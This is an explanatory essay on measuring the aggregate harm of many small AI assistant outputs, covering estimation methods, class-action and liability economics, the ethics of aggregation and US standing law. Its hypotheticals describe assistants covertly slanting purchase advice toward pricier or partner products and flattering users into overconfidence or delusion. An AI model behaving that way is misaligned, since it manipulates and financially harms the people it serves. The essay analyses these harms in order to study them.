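# Measuring the total harm from many small, private AI outputs

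## What counts as a small harm with a large total

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions from more than a billion people in private. Some answers leave the person slightly worse off, for example by giving a wrong date, praising a weak business plan, or recommending a slightly overpriced product. An *individually minor harm* is a loss like this, too small to justify a complaint or lawsuit by the person who bears it. The *aggregate harm* is the sum of a harm over everyone affected in a stated period, such as a year, and it can be large even when each person's loss is minor.

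As an invented example, suppose shoppers ask an AI assistant which kettle to buy, and its answers slightly favour a more expensive kettle that is no better than a cheaper one. Over a year, 10 million people follow the advice, and each pays $4 more than they otherwise would have. The total harm is $40 million.

The size of the harm depends on what "would have paid otherwise" means. It refers to the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the AI output, and the kettle case has two possible ones. If the shoppers would have had the same assistant without the slant, they lose $4 each. This comparison is useful for deciding whether the company should fix the slant. If they would have had no assistant, clicked on the first sponsored result and overpaid by $6, the slanted advice left them $2 better off. This comparison is useful for deciding whether people should shop with assistants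 at all.

The $40 million is also a gross figure. *Net harm* is the harm caused minus the harm prevented, both measured against what people would otherwise have done. If the same assistant talks 3 million other shoppers out of wasting $5 each, it prevents $15 million of losses, and the net harm is $25 million.

In law, a *negative-value claim* is one that costs more to bring than it can recover, such as a claim for $4. A *class action* is a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of many with similar claims, which allows small claims to be combined. *Standing* is the rule that a person must have suffered a real injury of their own to sue in a US federal court. This rule makes it hard for shoppers to sue if they cannot tell whether they overpaid.

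### Three ways to reach the same total

In the kettle case, everyone who followed the advice loses about the same amount. In a second invented case, an assistant gives 10 million people slightly careless advice about combining medicines, which raises each person's chance of a serious injury by one in a million. If each injury costs $4 million, the expected loss is again $4 per person and the total is $40 million, but about ten people bear all of it and the rest lose nothing.

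*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers who work on the safety of complex systems typically define risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. If combining them means multiplying them, the kettle and medicine cases get the same score, but the kettle harm is much easier to detect. Comparing 1,000 kettle buyers' receipts with the price of the cheaper kettle would reveal the $4 difference repeatedly. Interviewing 10,000 people who received the medicine advice would have about a 99% chance of finding none of the ten who were injured. Someone with a $4 million injury also has a much stronger reason to sue than someone who overpaid by $4, but would still have to prove that the assistant's answer caused the injury.

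Other losses fall on something people share, such as public knowledge. If an assistant gives 10 million people the same slightly wrong account of how their country counts its votes, the false belief harms each of them very little. But it damages public debate about the next close election, which no individual owns. Adding up the 10 million personal losses therefore gives a total near zero for a harm that may matter a good deal.

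Fearnley and colleagues use the term "systemic harms" for wide negative effects that reach past individuals to communities, social structures or ecosystems, such as the spread of misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms. They think safety engineers should add psychological harm to the physical harm they traditionally assess, but leave out systemic harms because existing methods of identifying and analysing risk cannot handle them. This is a judgement about engineering practice, and systemic harms could be real even if safety engineers cannot assess them. The same difficulty affects any attempt to calculate a total, because there is no loss per person to multiply.

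Harms to individuals are easy to confuse with harms to something shared. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, as saying that privacy problems, erosion of rights and misinformation are hard to notice one incident at a time but "add up to quite significant harms overall". Mylius is surely right that single incidents hide the scale. But these harms do not all add up in the same way, because a leaked medical detail is a loss to a particular person, while misinformation mostly damages something shared.

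A single habit of an assistant can also produce more than one pattern of harm. Most people whose business plans are overpraised probably waste a weekend, but for a few, flattery might feed a delusion. Booth reports a rise during 2025 in the category of incidents that includes what the press calls "ChatGPT psychosis". An estimate of "the harm from flattery" could count only the wasted weekends or only the delusions, and the two estimates would measure almost entirely different things.

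### Why private conversations are hard to observe

A conversation with an assistant normally leaves one copy with the user and one with the company, so a journalist or regulator has no public record to go back to. A misleading television advertisement, by contrast, leaves a recording, and everyone who watched it saw the same thing. A false post on a social network has a web address, and outsiders can often see roughly how many people viewed or shared it.

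The software also writes a new answer each time. Two people who ask about kettles in different words may get different recommendations, and so may one person who asks twice, so an outsider who sees a screenshot of one bad answer learns little about how common such answers are. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, so a researcher who tests it only in English is studying the main language of fewer than half its users.

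Users are poorly placed to help because the kettle they bought works. To discover the $4 loss, a shopper would have to find the cheaper model, check that it is as good, and then guess that the recommendation was part of a pattern rather than an ordinary mistake. Most people ask an assistant because they want to avoid that kind of research.

People now use real AI assistants when deciding what to buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT to choose software or plan a renovation, and reports that the company's advertising business has reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI states that it labels advertisements and keeps them separate from the answers, that advertising does not influence the answers, and that advertisers cannot access private conversations. A shopper cannot tell from their own screen whether advertising influenced an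 answer. The privacy of these conversations, which users have good reason to want, also prevents independent researchers from seeing them.

Public reporting of AI harms is also incomplete. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI mishaps, told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that global reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities, so a harm as small as an overpriced kettle would not qualify.

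### The four factors

Since nobody can watch the losses happen and count them, an estimate has to build the total from parts:

total harm = exposure × prevalence × chance that the output changes what happens × size of the loss

In symbols, H = N × p × c × L. For the kettle, suppose 200 million people each ask the assistant once during the year which product to buy (N). One in ten gets a slanted recommendation (p = 0.1). Half of the people who get one buy the more expensive product when they would otherwise have bought the cheaper one (c = 0.5), and each of them loses $4 (L). So H = 200,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 = $40 million.

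*Exposure* is the number of people who could have been harmed, or the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred. For the kettle, this means people who ask for shopping advice, a much smaller group than everyone who uses the assistant. Researchers can get this number from company usage figures, surveys, or panels of volunteers who let a firm track their browsing. Someone who asks six times about the same kettle counts as six conversations but loses $4 only once, so multiplying conversations by the loss per person gives too high an estimate.

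*Prevalence* is the share of conversations, messages or users that show a given feature, here a slanted recommendation. The company's logs are the most direct source, but outsiders can make partial estimates from test questions or chats that users donate. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies and researchers use a *classifier*, a program, often itself a language model, that labels each conversation as showing the feature or not. OpenAI's adoption study, which didn't measure harm, used a classifier to sort messages from a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts into 53 categories of use. It left out users under 18, which would matter much more in a study of harm.

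A classifier can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 shopping answers are slanted. If the classifier finds 800 of them, its *recall*, the share of true cases it finds, is 80%. If it also flags 90 of the 9,000 harmless answers, its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it flags, is 1%.

People probably forget the third factor, the chance that the output changes what happens, most often. Some shoppers ignore the advice, and others would have bought the more expensive kettle anyway. Researchers cannot use logs to tell these shoppers from those the answer influenced, because the purchase usually happens elsewhere and logs cannot record what someone would have bought without the answer. The natural way to estimate this chance is to run an experiment that randomly gives some people slanted answers and others neutral ones, then compare what they buy.

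Such an experiment usually yields an *effect per person*, the average change in an outcome that exposure causes in one person. In the kettle case, half the people who receive a slanted answer lose $4 and half lose nothing, so the effect is $2. That $2 already includes both c and L, so multiplying it by c again would wrongly halve the total. The effect also depends on whom the average covers. Averaged over all 200 million people who asked, whether or not they received a slanted answer, it is 20 cents.

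This third factor may grow as assistants start to act for people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google plans to have AI agents handle bookings and purchases inside Search. If an agent buys a kettle without showing the shopper a cheaper one, the shopper has little chance to overrule the choice.

The *size of the loss* is the average loss among people whose outcome the answer changed. Price data is enough to estimate it for a purchase, but someone has to choose a value for a wasted hour or a false belief, and the total then depends on that choice as much as on anything the researchers measured.

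If each factor describes exactly the group that the previous one leaves, multiplying them gives the correct total by arithmetic. In practice, the factors come from different sources. An estimator might take prevalence from one company's work-related chats and the effect from an experiment on students, then apply both to shoppers in forty countries, which compounds the errors in each factor.

### How many people use the assistants

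Exposure has the best public figures of any factor, though they are less precise than they look. In early December 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, with over 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, citing Business Insider). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo. Google's chief executive said in July that AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, also had more than 1 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

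Adding these figures up to more than 3 billion people would be a mistake, because many people use more than one of the services and a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once that month. Services with similar numbers of users can also differ in how much they are used. Rijo cites the measurement firm Comscore, which estimated that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants and Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error.

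Message counts would suit many harms better, but they are scarcer. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that figure for mid-2025, with about 330 million of the prompts coming from the United States. The number is presumably higher now, since ChatGPT has gained users and OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Even at the mid-2025 rate, if one answer in 10,000 left a user slightly worse off, there would be 250,000 such answers a day, or about 91 million a year.

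The risks vary by type of message. In its public usage data, OpenAI sorts messages into those that ask for information, those that ask ChatGPT to do something, and those that express a view or feeling. Wrong facts cause harm mainly in the first group, while flattery could appear in any of them.

At least one firm has published an estimate for shopping. Profound, which sells marketing analytics and so has some incentive to report a large number, estimates that the average active ChatGPT user has 0.54 commercial conversations a week, up from 0.38 a year before, and that these total 28 billion a year. The rate and the total are roughly consistent if ChatGPT has 1 billion active users. By that estimate, the 200 million shopping questions in the kettle example would be about 0.7% of ChatGPT's commercial conversations in a year.

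## Why economists add up small losses, and who objects

Economists care about the kettle buyers' $40 million mainly because of how it affects the company's choices. A company has a financial reason to prevent harm if it expects to pay for it, but otherwise it saves money by doing nothing. Fear of losing customers could also motivate the company to act, but shoppers who never learn that they overpaid have no reason to leave.

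### Paying for harm that nobody sues over

Simard, in *A View from Within the Fortune 500* (2014), writes the standard argument as an inequality. A rational firm invests in precautions only up to this limit:

spending on precautions ≤ expected harm × chance of liability + cost of defending the lawsuit

Suppose the AI company could remove the slant towards the expensive kettle by spending $2 million on testing and retraining. Shoppers would save $40 million, so the work is worth doing. But each shopper holds a negative-value claim, and nobody hires a lawyer to recover $4. The company therefore faces no liability and no legal costs, so it isn't worthwhile for the company to spend anything on the fix. Weber and Faure (2015), in *Dispersed losses in tort law*, likewise doubt that a rational victim of small, widespread harm would sue alone. Simard's own examples, which don't involve AI, are a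 manufacturer that sells a million gas grills with a false "Made in U.S.A." claim and an insurer that wrongly rounds premiums up to the next dollar on hundreds of thousands of policies.

A class action restores the threat by combining all the $4 claims into one lawsuit. It also evens up what the two sides can spend. Rosenberg and Spier use a mathematical model of litigation to show that separate lawsuits favour the defendant, which can spend in proportion to everything at stake, while each plaintiff has only an individual recovery to gain. In this example, the company would have $40 million at stake and each shopper only $4.

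Some wrongs never reach a court because nobody discovers them. Suppose a slanted assistant does $40 million of harm and courts catch one such assistant in four. If courts charge the company only for the harm, a company deciding whether to fix the slant expects to pay $10 million. For the expected payment to equal the harm, courts must charge $160 million, which is the harm divided by the chance of punishment (0.25 × $160 million = $40 million). Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle and traces it to Beccaria and Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use the same reasoning to argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

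The rule requires knowing the total harm and the chance of detection, and both are hard to get for private conversations. If courts actually catch only one slanted assistant in a hundred, the right payment for the same kettles is $4 billion.

Craswell thinks the multiplier is "almost never necessary", for two reasons. If the law sets a clear standard and courts apply it without mistakes, any penalty that makes compliance cheaper than violation is enough. And in most settings, courts punish bad offenders more often than marginal ones, so a firm that improves its conduct lowers its chance of punishment as well as the damages. Suppose the AI company can halve the harm to $20 million, and the milder slant is also harder to catch, so the chance of punishment falls from 25% to 10%. Without a multiplier, its expected payment falls from $10 million to $2 million, a saving of $8 million for preventing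 $20 million of harm. Multiplying damages by 2.5 would raise the saving to $20 million, equal to the harm prevented. Multiplying by four in both cases would raise it to $32 million, and the company would spend too much on precautions. Few legal systems calculate a multiplier case by case anyway. Ordinary civil suits use none, and American antitrust law triples the damages.

One can also question whether the $40 million is a loss at all, since the kettle makers receive it. A Cato Institute article on securities fraud argues similarly that shareholders suffer real financial harm only when insiders take gains out of the market, because otherwise one investor's loss is another's gain, and someone who trades often will be on both sides over the years. This doesn't help the AI company much, because kettle buyers never gain from a slanted recommendation, so their losses don't even out. But the kettle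 makers' gain does mean that society as a whole loses less than the $40 million shoppers lose.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

If lawsuits are rare, a government can instead tell firms what precautions to take. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares the two methods on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can afford to pay, whether anyone will sue, and administrative costs. A companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives two reasons why victims might not sue, both of which apply to the kettles: they might be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm might be "highly dispersed".

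In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise the combined cost of care and harm:

x + p(x)h

A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises something else, where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is everything the firm owns:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two expressions are the same and lawsuits produce the right amount of care. If q is zero, the second expression shrinks to x, so the firm spends nothing on care. Regulation doesn't depend on q, but Shavell's regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do. It therefore imposes one standard that suits the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones.

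In an invented example, the chance of a lawsuit determines whether regulation or lawsuits do more good. Two AI companies can each pay $2 million for an audit that halves the harm from slanted advice. The first company's advice does $40 million of harm and the second's does $1 million, so only the first audit is worth its cost. A regulator that cannot tell the companies apart orders both audits, which prevents $20.5 million of harm for $4 million, a gain of $16.5 million. With lawsuits alone and no damages multiplier, the first company buys the audit only if it saves more than $2 million in expected damages, which requires a chance of suit above one in ten. Lawsuits then produce a gain of $18 million, because the second company skips its audit. If the chance of suit is below one in ten, neither company buys the audit and the gain is zero.

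Private AI harms seem likely to fall below any such threshold, which favours regulation. But the company has the conversation logs and the regulator doesn't, and Shavell counts a private party's better knowledge as a reason to prefer liability. In his model, using both methods is best when the threat of suit is weak but not negligible, and regulation alone does as well as both when the threat is very weak.

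The problem remains when losses are larger. Keith Hylton, a law professor whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Positive-value claims and class-action deterrence*, studied claims that are worth bringing individually. Each victim would rather let somebody else pay for the first lawsuit and then benefit from the result. This temptation grows with the number of victims, so without class actions, the probability that any particular victim sues falls towards zero. This weakens deterrence but does not eliminate it. A company whose bad tax advice costs 100,000 small businesses $20,000 each might therefore face fewer suits than the size of the claims would suggest.

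### Whether class actions deter anyone

All of this assumes that companies respond to the threat of lawsuits, and researchers disagree about how much they do. *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?* (Fitzpatrick, 2022) lists five studies in which class actions deterred misconduct and one with contrary evidence. The review received funding from an endowment of the American plaintiffs' lawyers' association.

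The study most like the kettle case concerns white bread. Economists compared the markup on a loaf in different parts of the United States between 1965 and 1976 with the budget of the government's antitrust enforcers. A larger budget made no difference to markups until 1972. The economists concluded that this was when bakers began to face private class actions for price fixing. Settlements in those cases were almost ten times as large as the government's fines.

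The other four studies concern securities fraud. Two examined foreign companies that a 2010 Supreme Court decision shielded from American securities class actions, and found that the companies told their shareholders less afterwards. The contrary study found that Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones, although American securities law is tougher. Fitzpatrick gives it less weight because many other things differ between countries, which is fair. But his evidence covers a narrow range of wrongs, all of which left traces that an outsider could find in public prices or company filings. An AI company whose slanted answers leave no public trace might reasonably worry less about class actions.

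Fitzpatrick's argument is better supported for companies that have already been sued. In almost a quarter of the federal class settlements he examined over two years, the defendant had to change its behaviour. Several banks, for example, had been processing customers' debit card payments in the order that produced the most overdraft fees, and their settlements forbade it.

Simard is more doubtful. She sent a questionnaire to the chief lawyer of every company on the 2011 Fortune 500 list, asking about class actions over claims too small to bring individually. Forty-nine answered, from 31 industries. Of the 20 that rated their ability to foresee lawsuits based on novel legal theories, 75% rated it low, while of the 24 that rated their ability to foresee mature lawsuits, where earlier cases had settled most of the questions, 75% rated it high. Deterrence requires firms to foresee lawsuits, and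 they apparently can when the lawsuits are familiar.

The companies didn't seem to avoid lawsuits, however. Of 25 companies that had faced a mature lawsuit, 84% had faced an earlier one over a similar dispute. Simard also identified 16 companies that had good information about suits against competitors and used it in business decisions. Of those that answered, 53% had faced a mature suit, compared with 47% of the rest, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. She concludes that these class actions may deter less than people expect.

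The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Simard asked companies about the mature lawsuits they had faced, so a company that reformed after its first suit and never faced another is not counted. Her figures also don't distinguish firms that kept misbehaving from firms that changed and were sued anyway, as she acknowledges. Fitzpatrick cites the same survey in support of deterrence, because a quarter of the companies (five) rated their foresight moderate or high even for novel lawsuits.

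Simard describes a more direct experimental test of the principle of adding up losses. Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel had participants choose, over 30 rounds, how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefited everyone. Contributions declined over time when a participant who held back could owe damages for only one other person's loss, but stayed roughly stable when the damages covered the whole group's loss. This result is encouraging for the theory, but the participants always knew who had held back and by how much.

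The dispute extends to who should receive the money. A common complaint about class actions is that lawyers run them for their own benefit, while people with $4 claims get little or nothing. Gilles and Friedman (2006), in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*, agree that this happens but don't consider it a problem. (Friedman has represented both sides in such cases.) They argue that most people don't much care about recovering such a small sum, so all that matters is whether the wrongdoer pays the full social cost of its actions. In their view, self-interested lawyers are useful because the prospect of a large fee gets the case filed. They worry that the fee limits courts adopt to protect class members lead lawyers to settle for too little.

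Gold (2016) replies in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence* that paying victims can itself deter. Companies fear harm to their reputations as well as having to pay damages, and a lawsuit hurts a company's reputation only if the public takes it as a sign of wrongdoing. The public expects lawsuits to compensate people. If the money usually goes to lawyers and charities, the public comes to see class actions as shakedowns, and later ones do less harm to defendants' reputations. Gold contrasts Pepsi's $9 million settlement over the labelling of Naked Juice, of which $5.5 million was for customers, with Facebook's $9.5 million settlement over privacy, of which its users received nothing.

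Gold doesn't measure the reputational effect, and he accepts that higher fees would also bring more lawsuits, so the net result is unclear. The disagreement still affects what to measure. A court needs a good estimate of the total and can ignore who lost what if Gilles and Friedman are right, but it helps to know which shoppers received the slanted answer if Gold is.

### Whether tiny losses should be added at all

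Deterrence theory assumes that 10 million losses of $4 should be treated as a $40 million harm. Philosophers have argued about that assumption for decades. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim, who each press a button a thousand times on a machine attached to that victim. No single press makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the pain is severe. Then the method changes, and each torturer presses the button once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers were obviously still acting wrongly, and he concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

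Solove, a privacy scholar, similarly compares data privacy violations to bee stings, because one does little damage but thousands can kill. The comparison also fits an AI assistant that flatters someone slightly every day for five years. Each compliment changes little, but together they might leave that person badly overconfident.

But in Parfit's and Solove's examples, the small harms accumulate on the same person, whereas in the kettle case one company takes $4 from each of 10 million people and nobody bears the whole $40 million. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known case against adding harms across people. A technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once,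 however many viewers there are. On his contractualist view, a principle has to be one that no individual could reasonably reject, and no viewer's complaint about missing part of a match is nearly as strong as Jones's complaint about being left there.

Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), asks whether we should choose to save one stranger's life over another's because doing so would also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat is irrelevant, even as a tie-breaker, when lives are at stake.

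The kettle and medicine cases both total $40 million, so a regulator that simply adds up losses and has the budget to fix only one should be indifferent between them. Scanlon would tell it to fix the medicine advice, because no kettle buyer has a complaint nearly as strong as that of any of the ten people who are seriously injured.

Economists usually reply that the comparison should be made before anyone knows who will be hurt. At that point, each person who asks about medicines faces a one-in-a-million risk, and people routinely accept such risks for small benefits, as when they drive across town to save a few dollars. Alastair Norcross, a philosopher who defends aggregation, made a related argument in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Lower speed limits would save lives, but most of us accept higher ones for convenience, so we already let many small benefits outweigh some deaths.

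A contractualist can answer that drivers mostly run the risk for their own benefit, whereas the medicine users gain nothing from the careless advice. I think this is a good answer to the driving example, but it doesn't address the economists' more practical point. Most decisions about small harms weigh them against a financial cost rather than a grave harm, such as $40 million of overpayments against the $2 million cost of removing the slant. Someone who refuses to add up the overpayments has no way to object to how much a company takes in total, as long as it takes only $4 at a time.

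Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), defends a position between the two. He argues that smaller claims can be added together only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the largest claim on the other side. On this view, kettle losses could be added up and weighed against a company's costs, but no number of them could outweigh a death. Readers can take either view if an estimate lists overpayments and serious injuries on separate lines.

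### Small risks of serious harm

Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist, observed in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each had a very low risk, but there were so many of them that they had about half of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over, who faced a much higher risk, had only 13%.

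The same arithmetic could apply to flattery that feeds a delusion. Suppose 1,000 especially vulnerable users each have a 5% chance of serious harm in a year, and 100 million others each have a one-in-a-million chance. There would be 50 cases in the vulnerable group and 100 among everyone else, so a company that protected only the users it had identified as vulnerable would miss two-thirds of the harm. Scanlon's objection doesn't apply here, because we are adding up 150 cases of serious harm, and each victim has a strong complaint.

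Rose's observation depends on the low risk being real. If flattery never causes delusions in people without a particular vulnerability, the 100 million add no cases, and protecting the 1,000 is enough. A risk this low is as hard to detect as the medicine injuries, so someone who multiplies a guessed risk by a huge population can produce an alarming total even when the true risk is zero.

### Harm to shared knowledge

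The last objection to the simple sum is that it leaves out damage to what a society knows. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Unlike disinformation, careless speech is not intended to deceive. They worry that its subtle errors are easy to miss and accumulate, over time degrading what a society knows and making it more uniform. They find that existing European law imposes duties to tell the truth only in limited settings, and propose a wider duty for companies that provide language models.

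The most persuasive part of this argument is that the errors are uniform. If 10 million people misremember how their country counts its votes, their mistakes will differ somewhat, and they can correct one another. Asking a neighbour won't help if everyone got the same wrong account from the same assistant.

The cumulative damage is still more a prediction than a finding. To show it, researchers would have to compare what people believe with what they would have believed after using search engines, newspapers or their own guesses, all of which also contain errors. An assistant that is wrong about one thing and right about twenty others might improve public knowledge overall. A legal duty to tell the truth also has drawbacks. A company that fears penalties for errors could make its assistant refuse difficult questions, and somebody would have to decide what is true on contested subjects.

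In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm. An individual harm sets back the interests of one person. A collective harm sets back the interests of a group and is the sum of what its members suffer, as when a face recognition system works badly for people with darker skin. A societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, and goes beyond the sum of individual losses. Under these definitions, the overpriced kettles are a collective harm, and careless speech about vote counting is mainly a societal one.

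Smuha argues that laws relying on individuals to complain handle societal harm badly. People may not know it has happened, may each suffer too little to complain, or may not care enough about an interest they share with everyone else. She looks to environmental law for remedies, including public access to information, continuous monitoring, and a right to go to court without showing personal injury.

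An economist might object that societal interests are only the interests of people, including future people, so a complete sum of individual losses would include them. That may be true in principle, but nobody can yet work out each person's share. A more serious problem is that "societal harm" has no natural limit. It could include almost any change that someone dislikes, such as blander prose or fewer visits to libraries. Without a loss per person to check, critics and companies can each claim whatever size of harm suits them. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the shared interest directly, for example by testing each year what share of voters know how their votes are counted. They would still have to show how much of any decline the assistants caused.

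## Class actions and the right to sue

Ten million kettle buyers who lost $4 each could sue as a group only if a court found their claims similar enough to try together. In a US federal court, each buyer would also need to have been personally injured to collect damages. Both conditions are hard to meet for private AI conversations, and many users have accepted terms that rule out class actions.

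### How a court combines small claims

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained its requirements in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997). The class must be too large for everyone to join the lawsuit, and its members must share some question of law or fact. Its representatives must have claims typical of the class and protect the other members' interests. If the class seeks damages, common questions must normally also "predominate over any questions affecting only individual members", and a class action must be better than the other ways of resolving the dispute. The result binds every member who does not opt out.

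The class in Amchem failed. Twenty former asbestos manufacturers wanted one settlement to cover hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, including people who might fall ill decades later. Class members had been exposed to different asbestos products for different lengths of time. Some had cancer and others had no symptoms, and their smoking histories made it harder to tell what had caused their illnesses. Their interests also conflicted, because the sick wanted large payments at once, while the healthy needed a fund that would keep its value. Many did not know they had been exposed, and the Supreme Court doubted that adequate notice could ever reach "legions so unselfconscious and amorphous".

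Ginsburg added that certain consumer fraud cases readily meet the predominance test. The kettle case might be one of them, since every buyer lost about the same amount in the same way. The careless medicine advice is closer to the asbestos case, because the people it harmed took different drugs and had different medical histories, and almost everyone who received the advice is unharmed.

The Seventh Circuit's *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc.* (2004) involved much smaller losses. A bank and a tax preparer had made short-term loans to people waiting for tax refunds, often at annual interest rates above 100%. The 17 million borrowers allegedly believed that the preparer was acting for them, when it was taking an undisclosed fee from the bank. An AI assistant that secretly took a commission on kettles would be doing something similar.

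The defendants complained that a class of millions was unmanageable. Judge Richard Posner replied that a single lawsuit saves more when the class is larger. An earlier settlement had capped damages at $15 for people with one loan and $30 for those with more. Without a class action, Posner wrote, there would be no lawsuits at all, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". He added that a class action would have to be very unwieldy to be worse than letting a massive fraud go unpunished.

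Posner also suggested a way to deal with differences between class members. A court can first decide whether the defendants broke the law, which doesn't depend on the number of borrowers, and then determine in later proceedings who was deceived and what each person lost. A federal judge in Georgia had refused to certify a similar class in 1996 because he thought those individual questions would outweigh the common one. Posner doubted that approach.

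His method would help if the slant in an AI assistant came from a single decision, such as an instruction to favour a partner's products. Whether the company gave the instruction, and whether it was deceptive, would be common questions even if no two shoppers read the same words. The method would help less if the assistant made many unrelated mistakes, such as giving one shopper the wrong voltage and inventing a discount for another, because a court would have to examine them separately.

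The second stage remains a problem even when the first succeeds. A hearing on whether one shopper would have bought the cheaper kettle anyway would cost far more than $4. Posner expected that defendants who lost on the common question would usually settle, and he was probably right. But a settlement depends on what the lawyers can negotiate, so it may be a poor measure of the true total. The first settlement in Carnegie was for $25 million, or about $1.47 per borrower if all of them had claimed. The appeals court threw it out in 2002, partly because it feared collusion between the defendants and the class lawyers. Klerman, a law professor, describes how defendants facing several competing class actions can hold a "reverse auction", in which they make the class lawyers compete to settle for the least money.

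Class actions against AI companies would be easier to run in one respect, which is finding the people affected. Someone who bought a misleadingly labelled snack with cash is almost impossible to find, but an AI company usually has an email address for each account and a record of what its assistant told the user, at least until the user or the company deletes it. A court could order the company to search those records and notify the people affected, but the lawyers would first need enough evidence to get the case that far.

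### Who has been injured

Standing comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to genuine disputes. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued, alleging that a website had published a false profile of him that included the wrong job and marital status. The Supreme Court held that a company's violation of a statute does not automatically give someone the right to sue. The person must also have suffered a "concrete" injury, meaning one that actually exists. As an example, the justices said it was hard to imagine a wrong zip code harming anyone.

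Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a large class in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold a service that checked customers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned of the problem in 2011, when a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell him a car on credit. A jury awarded $60 million to a class of 8,185 people, and an appeals court cut this to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as* (2021).

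The Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that most of the class should receive nothing. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 members to other businesses during the seven months at issue. Those members had standing because their injury resembled defamation, which courts have long recognised. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the plaintiffs had not proved that any business saw it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

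These 6,332 people also argued that they had faced a risk of harm, since TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. Kavanaugh answered that a woman who gets home safely has no claim for damages against a reckless driver who was swerving a quarter of a mile behind her. He also pointed out that many class members would learn of their "injury" only when they received a cheque compensating them for it.

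That last remark concerned people who had faced only a risk, so it does not necessarily rule out claims by users who never learn that an assistant misled them. The opinion treats a loss of money as an obvious example of a concrete injury, and a shopper who unknowingly overpays by $4 has lost money. But that shopper has no reason to call a lawyer and no evidence to put in a complaint.

Proving who lost the $4 is harder. The Supreme Court held that every class member needs standing to recover damages. But only half of the 20 million people who received a slanted recommendation lost money because of it, and no one can tell which half from conversation logs. The Court left open whether a judge can certify a class before anyone has separated the injured members from the rest. The justices agreed to consider a related question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in 2025 without answering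 it.

Some small harms from AI would probably fail the test. If 10 million people believe a slightly wrong account of how their country counts votes, but none of them acts differently as a result, their position is much the same as that of the TransUnion class members who complained about confusing letters. Only Ramirez could recover on those claims, because there was no evidence that anyone else had been confused by the letters or had even opened them. The Court added that an "informational injury that causes no adverse effects" is not enough.

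Privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the test for concrete injury is badly flawed and that the Court took over a decision that belongs to legislatures. Their objection is strongest for losses that are real but hard to prove individually, since a legislature can set a fixed sum for each violation. Kavanaugh reasoned that without this test, Congress could let almost anyone sue almost any company for breaking almost any federal law, and that enforcing the law on behalf of the public is the executive branch's job.

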